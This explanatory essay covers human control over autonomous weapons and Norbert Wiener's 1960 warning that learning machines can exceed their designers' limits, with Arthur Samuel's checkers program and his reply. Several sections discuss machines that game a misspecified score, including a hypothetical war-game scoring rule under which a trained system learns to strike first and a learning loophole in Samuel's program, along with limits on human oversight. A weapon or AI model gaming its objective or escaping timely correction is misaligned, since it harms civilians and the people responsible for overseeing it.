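# Human control over autonomous weapons, and whether machines can exceed their designers' limits

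## Autonomous weapons, learning systems and what control means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Selecting a target means choosing a particular object or person to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Armed forces have used crude weapons of this kind for more than a century. Newer ones carry cameras, computers and sometimes software trained on data. Much of the argument about them concerns human control, that is, whether the people who build, launch and supervise such a weapon know what it will do, can stop it in time, and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

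### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on its size, age or sophistication. Nearly the same test appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and in a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The draft international definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of a group of government experts who meet under a UN weapons convention, adds the verb "identify", so that the weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target".

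In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems by their ability to understand "higher level intent and direction" rather than by their function. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this seems to require something close to general artificial intelligence, so the definition would exclude the weapons that worry people today.

An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a general description of what to hit, such as the radar signature of a class of warship or the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. Once the weapon is activated, its sensors compare the surroundings with the profile, and a match triggers a strike. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly which object it will hit, or when or where, and this uncertainty causes most of the legal and moral problems.

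A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a pilot at a distant console watches the video, picks the target and fires. The operator of a guided missile also picks a particular ship or aircraft, and the missile then steers itself there. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning that it engages only targets a person has selected, however much of the flying and aiming it does itself.

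The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on how crews use them. Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch and lock on to whatever is then in view. The U.S. Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view at that moment. The operator may also select a group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests this rule with a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether a person or the swarm selected those targets.

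The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radar emitters without anyone choosing the specific target, which arguably makes it autonomous by the American definition. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. So the same drone could be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its owner uses it.

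### Autonomy, AI and learning

Autonomy, artificial intelligence and learning are different properties, though people often treat them as one. A contact mine at sea explodes when a hull touches it, without any person's approval, yet nobody would call it intelligent. An automatic ship-defence gun is more elaborate. Its radar follows fast incoming objects, and its computer opens fire when their speed and course fit fixed criteria. It too can act without a person's approval, but it does not learn, so its criteria stay the same from one missile to the next.

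Artificial intelligence is the loosest of the three terms. It covers any software that does tasks people usually do by thinking, including software that follows rules its programmers wrote by hand. "Learning system" is a narrower term for software whose behaviour comes partly from training on data or experience. Such a system need not be a weapon. Decision-support software, which proposes targets or actions and leaves approval to a person, may get all its behaviour from training and still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it. Contact mines use no AI, so a ban on AI in weapons would not cover them.

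The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon leaves them out of its directive. The disagreement is about which rules should cover mines, not how they work. Concern about control is older than computers. In 1907, states agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea, including some that required the mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them.

### How training sets behaviour

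Suppose an engineer wants a program to tell tanks from trucks in photographs. Handwritten rules, such as looking for tracks or a turret, work badly because tanks appear at odd angles, half hidden or in bad light. So she instead writes a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values.

She then feeds in a photograph that a person has already labelled. The formula combines the brightness of each pixel with the weights and produces a score, perhaps 0.4 on a scale where 1 means "tank". If the photograph does show a tank, the score is too low by 0.6. The training procedure works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the direction that makes it smaller. With $E$ for the error, $w$ for one weight and $\eta$ for a small step size, the rule is

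$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The computer repeats this over many photographs, perhaps millions of times, until the errors are small. The program's information about tanks is stored in the weights, not in a description that someone wrote.

Training by trial and error works similarly. The program acts, often in a simulation, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the outcome. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actions that preceded high scores more likely. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. If an action scores well without achieving what they want, training still makes it more likely.

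The engineer in this story has the formula, the photographs and every weight, and she can find out what the program does with any given picture by running it. But she has no reliable way of knowing its answer for pictures she has not run, and she cannot run them all, because even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades can take about $10^{9864}$ different forms. She can therefore test only a sample. She can learn a lot from a good sample about conditions like those she sampled, but conditions change in war, and an enemy will change them deliberately.

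Training also adjusts the program to use anything in the photographs that reduces the error. If every tank in the collection happened to stand on bare earth, the program may learn to use bare earth as a sign of a tank, and a test on photographs from the same collection will not reveal the mistake. Hand-written rules can also produce unexpected results, but an engineer can usually trace them to a line somebody wrote, whereas millions of weights contain no such line.

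A weapon built with machine learning does not have to keep learning in use. Engineers can freeze its weights before it is fielded, and then the same input will normally give the same output. A weapon that keeps learning after activation is a harder case, because it is no longer the same system that was tested. US policy requires a system to be tested again if learning changes how it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

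The ICRC concludes that if a weapon's workings prevent its user from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, the law already forbids its use as indiscriminate. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the international text.

All weapons are unpredictable to some degree, so perfect prediction cannot be the standard. No gunner knows exactly where a shell will land, but shells mostly scatter around the point of aim. An error by a recognition program may send the weapon to a different object anywhere in the area it searches, and a commander cannot tell from the measured average error rate which object that will be.

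### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels are commonly used to describe human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the attack after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches the first label to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Supervised weapons still count as autonomous under the American definition because they need no approval to fire.

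Officials use these labels to reassure the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a shift expected in revised American targeting doctrine, from people initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

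Even when accurate, the label "in the loop" describes only a person's place in the procedure. It applies both to an officer who studies a building for a day before approving a strike and to one who approves a strike after looking at a coloured box on a screen for a few seconds. It doesn't indicate what the officer has seen, whether they understand how the software arrived at the box, or whether they have time to find out.

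Time matters as much for the person on the loop. If a ship's radar first picks up a missile 15 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second, the operator has 50 seconds to notice the gun's reaction, work out whether the radar track really is a missile, and decide whether to veto. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but whether a tired sailor at a particular console can do so depends on training and has to be tested. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that militaries may have to design and use such weapons at human speed, and that the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it operates.

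The labels do not even reliably rank weapons by how well people can foresee the result. A commander who mines a channel that only enemy warships use is out of the loop once the mines are in the water. That commander may still have a better idea of what the mines will hit than the officer has of what is inside the coloured box.

### What the law asks of the person

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack that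 turns out to be unlawful.

Autonomous weapons make it harder for people to carry out these duties. The user has to judge the attack when activating the weapon, before anyone knows the target, the time or the place. The ICRC therefore holds that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance about every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active. This is manageable when the targets are warships in an empty stretch of sea, but it looks close to impossible in a city, where a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it in sensor data, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering.

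The American government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may well be right for a given weapon. But accuracy measures how well the weapon finds what fits its target profile. Whether the thing that fits is still a lawful target is a separate judgement, so even a very accurate weapon can hit something that it would be unlawful to attack.

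### Effective control and morally adequate control

Writers on autonomous weapons refer to meaningful, effective and appropriate control, sometimes all together, as the ICRC (2019) did in a paper on the technical aspects. Just Security objects that people use such terms interchangeably until none has a clear meaning. At least two ideas need to be distinguished. Effective control is the ability to know what a system is doing and to change it in time to prevent harm. Morally adequate control is enough control for a person to judge the use of force and be justly held responsible for it.

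An operator may know what a weapon is doing and be able to stop it, yet lack the information to judge whether she should. Suppose she supervises a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Her screen shows that it has picked out a bus, and she has a full minute and a working abort button. The screen marks the bus as a troop transport, based on an hour-old report that she cannot see. Since then the soldiers have got off and the bus has gone back to carrying civilians. The ICRC's working paper uses this change of status as an example. She has no means of judging whether to abort, so if she lets the strike go ahead, it would be unjust to blame her alone for the deaths.

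It is less clear how far morally adequate control depends on being able to intervene at the last moment. The ICRC wants supervision and timely deactivation, but where these are not possible it would accept a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. On that view, a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that can no longer be recalled, provided that its targets, area and lifetime were narrow enough to judge beforehand. Responsibility then depends on predicting what the weapon will do, and training makes its behaviour difficult to predict.

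In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, claimed that learning machines can exceed some of the limits of the people who design them. Surprising its designers doesn't prove that a machine has done so, since a faulty machine surprises them too. The questions are whether Wiener was right and, if so, whether people keep adequate control over such machines.

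## Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that exceed their designers

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy. Wiener adapted the four-page article, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, from a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December.

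Wiener argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He limited the claim to "some" limitations. He thought the human brain was a far better control apparatus than any machine at the higher levels of reasoning, and he expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He even granted that, in principle, people may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, sooner or later. But that understanding might come only after the machine had finished its task, or after several generations.

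### From gunnery to learning machines

Wiener had worked on weapons himself. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he volunteered to help Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Over the next few years, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), he worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be a few moments later. Gunners needed one because shells take time to arrive. If a bomber flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes 20 seconds to reach it, the gunner has to aim two kilometres ahead, and the pilot may turn in that time. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Wiener tried to model such evasive turns in 1942 by chasing one spotlight with another in a darkened classroom, but failed. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces cybernetics to this work. The central idea of cybernetics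 is feedback, which means using information about the results of one action to correct the next.

After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947. He wrote that the only practical use of such missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. He admitted that the company could probably get the paper from the government anyway. He objected to the people who would have the missiles, and nothing in the letter suggests that he feared losing control of the missiles.

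Wiener (1950) took a similar view in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he discussed an imagined governing machine that would collect data on markets and public opinion and work out the best political decisions. He thought it far too crude to take control of humanity. He considered such machines "helpless by themselves" and saw the danger in some people using them to control everyone else. But he also warned in the same chapter that a machine that can learn is in no way obliged to make the decisions people would have made or would accept, although he wrote that the technique of building learning machines was still very imperfect.

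By 1959 Wiener had a working example in a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program adjusted how it judged positions based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat Samuel. This probably explains the sharper tone of the 1960 paper better than any change in Wiener's philosophy.

### Originality and foresight

The first premise of Wiener's 1960 argument is that learning machines show originality. His evidence was that Samuel's program used tactics Samuel had not foreseen and gave the factors in its strategy weights he had not chosen.

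One objection is that everything Samuel's program did came from Samuel, because he built it. In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener accepted that this is true in one sense, since the designer builds in the capacity to learn. But the designer need not foresee every habit the machine acquires. If Samuel had foreseen them all, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty in beating his own program. This seems right, since a person can cause something without being able to predict it, as the engineer who trained the tank program did.

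Wiener drew too much from this when he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel's defeats show that he could not predict the program's moves well enough to win, but he could still switch it off, and with some practice he learned to beat it again. Unforeseen behaviour is dangerous only when it can do harm before anyone corrects it. Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusions in a reply in *Science* later that year.

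A designer can also limit what a machine can learn. In the early 1950s Wiener distinguished between preferences, which experience can change, and constraints, which it can't. If the designer builds in the rules of chess as constraints, the machine can learn new tactics but will never make an illegal move. If he leaves the rules open to learning, the machine may start doing something else entirely, without notice. The 1960 paper does not mention this distinction, although the distinction is directly relevant to how far a learning machine can escape control.

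### The timing condition

The second premise is that machines act much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, so a machine can outdo a person at a task without being more intelligent. People may then work out what the machine was doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to prevent anything. Wiener concluded that human understanding of a machine has to keep pace with the machine's performance to be useful in preventing disaster. He compared the problem to that of a driver whose car has already hit a wall by the time he reacts to seeing it.

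He wrote no formula, but the condition is easy to state as one:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

Here $T$ is the time from the start of the trouble until nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The four terms on the left are the times people need to notice the trouble, understand it, decide what to do and do it.

Take a driver travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, who needs 1.5 seconds to see the wall, realise what it is and press the brake. The car covers $30 \times 1.5 = 45$ metres in that time. If the brakes then slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs a further

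$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 64 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The driver therefore has to see the wall from at least 109 metres away.

Now suppose that fog hides the wall until the car is 100 metres away. Once the car is 64 metres from the wall, the harm is unavoidable because even full braking will not stop it in time. The car covers the 36 metres to that point in 1.2 seconds, so $T$ is 1.2 seconds, but the driver needs 1.5. He recognises the danger, makes the right decision and brakes as hard as he can. His brakes work, but because he is 0.3 seconds late, he still hits the wall at about 11 metres a second.

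Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) treats speed as the most basic reason for Wiener's fear, and offers the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 as a later parallel. American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, and people later blamed a chain reaction among computerised trading programs. The crash fits Wiener's example of the driver well, but he also gave a slow example, which shows that speed is only part of the problem.

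Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The factory makes more bottles than people will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped. Wiener gave no other figures, but suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day and sells 40,000. Each bottle costs five cents to make, so the surplus ties up $500 a day. If the owner can afford to have $75,000 tied up in unsold stock, he is ruined after 150 days, about 30 days before he learns of the surplus.

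He has five months and can stop production in an afternoon, so the factory is not too fast for him in the way the car was too fast for the driver. Nearly all the delay comes from $t_{\text{notice}}$, which he could shorten by sending someone to count the stock every 30 days. If he then took a week to work out why the stock was growing and another week to decide, he could stop the machines on about day 45 and lose $22,500, without needing a slower factory or a better switch.

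Wiener noted that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. One of his examples was the individual scientist, who can judge only a small part of how science affects society because the process lasts much longer than a career.

### A working switch is not enough

Wiener's third premise is that being able to change a machine's course does not help people who lack the information to know that they should. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound. The patient cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about what position he is in or whether he is about to fall. Wiener thought this could disable a person as badly as paralysis.

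In the timing condition, paralysis makes $t_{\text{act}}$ infinite, and ataxia makes $t_{\text{notice}}$ or $t_{\text{understand}}$ infinite. Either makes control fail. An inspector who presses a weapon's abort button and sees the weapon stop has tested only for paralysis. To test for ataxia, she would have to put an operator at the console, give him only the information he would have in combat, include some attacks that he should stop, and count how many he stops in time.

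Learning makes this worse. Wiener argued that when a machine is programmed to learn, its designers and operators lack an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions, and of the real tactical purpose of many of its moves. A person watching such a machine may see everything it does and still not know whether a strange move is a mistake or the start of a good plan. Stopping every strange move would defeat the purpose of building the machine, but if she waits to see how each one turns out, it may be too late to intervene.

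Giving an operator more information does not always help, because reading it takes time. A screen that shows forty measurements may help her notice a fault sooner, but she may need longer to understand it. Wiener did not discuss this, but it follows from his argument that the times have to be added.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for us to intervene, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we give it at the start is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

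Wiener illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a wish-granting talisman to wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The father gets the money he asked for, but he had not thought to say that he did not want it if his son had to die for it.

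People who quote Wiener's line can easily miss that its conclusion is conditional. Someone who can watch a machine's results and change course can begin with a rough statement of purpose and improve it. In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that people usually reach their goals by comparing intermediate results with what they expected, and that they can turn back before it is too late. If a machine allows no inspection until the end, its designer has to foresee every step instead of looking a little way ahead and handling difficulties as they arise.

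In the bottle factory example, checking the results and setting a better goal can substitute for each other. The owner could have kept the crude goal of maximum production and counted his stock each month, or programmed the factory to make only as many bottles as it had sold and counted less often. With a weapon that nobody can recall, the only protection is to set the right goal in advance.

Taken strictly, Wiener's condition seems to rule out fast, irrevocable machines for purposes as complicated as winning a war while sparing civilians, because it is hard to see how anyone could be "quite sure" of such a purpose. It allows them for narrow purposes, such as shooting down missiles that are about to hit a ship, though even then the designers have to be sure that the machine can tell a missile from an airliner.

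Wiener changed his mind about which machines follow instructions too literally. In the early 1950s he had compared machines that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because they do literally what people ask. He compared learning machines to the djinnee in the *Arabian Nights*, which comes out of its bottle with plans of its own. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. His later view is better, since training rewards whatever raises the score. A trained machine can combine both faults by pursuing a badly specified goal with a tactic that nobody foresaw.

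### Winning a war on points

Wiener's 1960 paper applies this to nuclear weapons. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a "push-button war". Automata that did not learn, he thought, were probably already in use in this field.

Such a machine would need experience to learn from, but real nuclear wars could not provide it. Fighting enough of them to train the machine would probably wipe out humanity first, and in any case the weapons would have changed before the lessons were complete. The programmers would therefore have to use war games, as armies already did to train officers, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

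A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the programmers score each simulated war as

$$S = E - O - cL$$

where $E$ is the number of enemy missile silos destroyed, $O$ the number of their own silos lost, $L$ the number of their own cities lost and $c$ the penalty for each city. In the simulation, striking first destroys 80 enemy silos and costs 30 silos and 20 cities. Holding fire scores zero. If the programmers leave cities out, so that $c = 0$, striking first scores 50 and training will favour it. With a penalty of 5 points a city, it scores $50 - 100 = -50$, and training will favour holding fire.

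The programmers can correct the score only if they think to count lost cities, and they must then choose a penalty for each one. Any penalty below 2.5 points makes striking first score better again. They also need to know how many cities the enemy's reply would destroy. If they keep the penalty at 5 but assume a loss of 8 cities instead of 20, striking first scores $50 - 40 = 10$, and the machine learns to attack.

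Wiener worried about that last kind of error in 1964. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so all estimates of the hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow were conjecture. He suspected that people who gave low estimates would look patriotic, and that generals, admirals and missile companies had an interest in believing such a war could still make sense. He added that war games had always lagged behind real war, but that earlier periods at least had veterans who could recognise a bad game.

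Human officers who learn from the same games may pick up the same mistakes, but they also know things that are not in the rules. A colonel who has spent a month winning war games by sacrificing cities still knows that he lives in a city himself, whereas a machine trained only on the score has only the score to go by. Wiener did not think people were a sure protection either. He had written in the early 1950s that bureaus, armies and corporations can act as machines of flesh and blood, and are just as dangerous if people ask them the wrong questions.

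Wiener's argument is also hardest to test for nuclear war. He predicted what training a machine on the wrong score would do, but he had no experimental evidence. Engineers have since trained combat programs in simulation, and they can check what those programs learn, at least for smaller engagements.

Wiener accepted some use of computers in military planning. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he rejected systems that would tell people when to push the button. He wanted systems that would show what would happen if people pushed it in many different circumstances and, above all, when they should not push it. Such a system would leave the choice of purpose to people, but it would still depend on the same conjectures about the damage.

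### Can a servant be both intelligent and obedient?

Wiener also argued that intelligence conflicts with obedience, regardless of a machine's speed. Slave owners, he wrote in 1960, want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. As machines became more capable, he thought, they would bring closer the catastrophe imagined by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines come to rule people.

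This does not follow as he stated it. Intelligence, in the sense he needs, is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and subservience depends on whose goal it is, so a brilliant servant could want only to carry out his master's wishes. The Greek slave had goals of his own and good reason to resent his master. Nothing in the paper shows that a machine acquires goals of its own by becoming more skilful.

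A weaker version of the argument is sound. The master can lose control without any rebellion, because he understands less than the slave does. Suppose the Greek slave is perfectly loyal, and his Roman master asks him whether to buy a cargo of grain, in a market the slave understands and he does not. If the master always follows the advice, the slave is making the decisions, but if he overrules advice he cannot judge, he loses the benefit of the slave's intelligence. He also has no good way to find out whether the slave is loyal, because he cannot tell honest advice from clever dishonest advice.

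Another difficulty is that orders are never complete. Wiener retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. The broom follows the order literally. A more intelligent servant would stop when the tub was full, but it would have to guess what the apprentice meant and would sometimes be wrong. Obeying an order perfectly can therefore conflict with intelligently serving the person who gave it, even if the servant shares all of that person's aims.

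By 1964 Wiener was closer to this weaker version. He told U.S. News & World Report that robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. He said that if people allowed themselves to become less intelligent than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

### Handles, failsafes and human critics

*God and Golem* also says more than the 1960 paper about what people might do. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he saw a tree ahead. Such a handle helps only if there is time to use it, and the passenger must also be able to see the danger, as he can through a car's windscreen.

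Wiener thought less of the "failsafe" devices then in fashion as a protection against accidental nuclear war. A failsafe makes a machine fail harmlessly, as when an engineer designs a pump to empty itself instead of bursting. He considered this legitimate and useful against a danger people already understand, but of very little value against one they have not recognised, because they don't know which failure to make harmless. He accepted that failsafes might be necessary but emphatically denied that they were sufficient.

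More hopefully, Wiener proposed combining people and machines from the start. He suggested that a translation machine could offer many versions of each sentence for an expert to choose from, and that the expert's choices could gradually train the machine. He wanted the same for medical diagnosis, where a machine might pick out facts for the doctor but need not complete the diagnosis alone. In this design, a person takes part while the alternatives are still visible, rather than only approving a finished answer.

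The arrangement depends on having an expert who can recognize a good answer. A translator can read both languages, but Wiener pointed out that there are no experts in atomic war. He also doubted that people would always want to do the judging, because he thought some like machines for letting them place responsibility for a terrible decision elsewhere. He compared this to the blank cartridges mixed in with the live ones for some firing squads, so that no soldier has to believe he fired a fatal shot. He expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. Such an official could have a working switch, good information and plenty of time, and still not use the switch.

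## Samuel's checkers program and his reply to Wiener

Wiener's evidence that a machine could outdo its maker came mainly from a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in his spare time to study how computers might learn. Samuel had a version running in 1952, finished one that learned in 1955, and showed it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which he published in July 1959, explained how the program worked and how well it played. In September 1960 he published a refutation of Wiener.

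### How the program chose a move

No computer can play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of move, so a machine that considered three every billionth of a second would still need $10^{21}$ centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and used the scores to pick a move. Choosing a move usually took up to about 30 seconds on an IBM 704 computer.

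The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If a capture was pending, it looked further, up to a limit of 20 moves, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is unreliable.

The program chose its moves by assuming that the opponent would make the replies that were worst for the program. Suppose a bold move leads to a position worth +50 or to one worth −7, depending on the opponent's reply, while a cautious move leads to +4 or +3. The program could reach +50 only if the opponent cooperated, and a sensible opponent would not, so the bold move is worth −7 and the cautious one +3. The program worked backwards through the tree of possible moves in this way, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

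The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the difference in pieces, control of the centre, and mobility, which is roughly the number of squares a side can move to:

$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ measures how far the program is ahead or behind on one feature, and each $w$ is the weight of that feature. Take just two features, pieces with a weight of 4 and mobility with a weight of 1. Move A leads to a position that is +1 on pieces and −2 on mobility. Move B leads to one that is 0 on pieces and +3 on mobility. The scores are

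$$S_A = 4(1) + 1(-2) = 2, \qquad S_B = 4(0) + 1(3) = 3$$

so the program picks B and passes up the chance to win a piece. If the weight of mobility falls to ½, A scores $4 - 1 = 3$ and B scores only 1.5, and the program takes the piece. The board is the same in both cases, and so are the rules for choosing a move.

### How the program learned

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler kind, which he called rote learning, the program stored positions from play along with the scores it had calculated for them. If it had scored a position by looking three moves ahead and later reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it could use the stored score and in effect look six moves ahead. The program also deleted positions it had not used for a while, because searching a long list took time.

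This version learned to open well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle-game play hardly improved. It had about 53,000 positions on tape, and Samuel thought it would need at least twenty times as many to improve significantly. He rated it a better-than-average novice.

In the other kind of learning, the program changed its own weights. Samuel had it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost repeatedly, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end.

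Alpha needed a way to test its weights during a game. At each turn it calculated a new score by looking ahead from the current position, and compared it with the score it had given the board at its previous turn. The new score was usually the better guide because it drew on later positions. If it was higher than the old one, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour had probably deserved more weight, and if it was lower, they had probably deserved less.

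For each feature the program kept a running figure, $C$, of how well that feature had predicted these changes. Samuel's rule for updating it amounts to

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + \frac{s - C_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

where $s$ is +1 if the feature pointed the right way and −1 if it pointed the wrong way. $N$ starts at 16 and grows with experience to no more than 256, so that a single surprise matters less and less. If mobility stands at 0.40 and then points the wrong way while $N$ is 16, its figure drops to $0.40 - 1.40/16 = 0.3125$. The program gave the largest weight to the feature with the highest figure and scaled down the rest, always in powers of two. A feature that kept promising more than it delivered might therefore go from a weight of 1 to a weight of ½, as mobility did in the example. Samuel wrote the rule, but he did not write the ½.

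Samuel did fix the list of features the program could choose from. The list held 38 features besides the difference in pieces, and the program used 16 at a time. It could not change the weight on pieces, because Samuel regarded that weight as part of the instructions that defined the task. He wrote that if the sign of that one term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away.

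The fixed weight also closed a loophole in Alpha's learning rule, which rewarded scores that agreed with later scores. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a feature can produce this agreement without having anything to do with good play. For example, if the program based its score on the number of squares on the board, which never changes, its scores would always agree perfectly, and it would meet its learning target without learning to play checkers.

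In Wiener's slightly different account of the method, the machine stopped from time to time to determine which weights best matched the games it had won. Samuel's program used wins to decide whether Beta should copy Alpha, but during a game it could learn only from its own later scores, which is why the loophole existed.

### How soon it beat its author

Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Wiener's figure was 10 to 20 hours, and in 1964 Wiener made it "a day or so". The two men may just have counted differently. Samuel's first series of 28 learning games averaged 68 moves each, and at 30 seconds a move they would have taken

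$$28 \times 68 \times 30 \text{ seconds} \approx 16 \text{ hours}$$

By the end of that series, the program was approaching what people described as a better-than-average standard. Sixteen hours falls within Wiener's range. Samuel's own figure would cover 14 to 18 games at that speed, by which time some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable".

Samuel published no score of his own games against the program, so the claim that it beat him rests on his word and Wiener's. It is also unclear from their accounts how long its advantage lasted. Wiener wrote in 1964 that Samuel had been able to win again after some instruction and practice. But that October, Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program "now consistently beats him". Samuel had kept working on the program, so Wiener may have been describing an earlier version.

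### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

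Wiener had set out to reject this belief. Samuel was better placed than almost anyone to defend it, since he had written the program that Wiener used as evidence against it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts assured readers that electronic brains were no threat to man's world.

The belief was already more than a century old. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, answered her in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was often only because he had calculated carelessly, so his surprise is weak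 evidence by itself.

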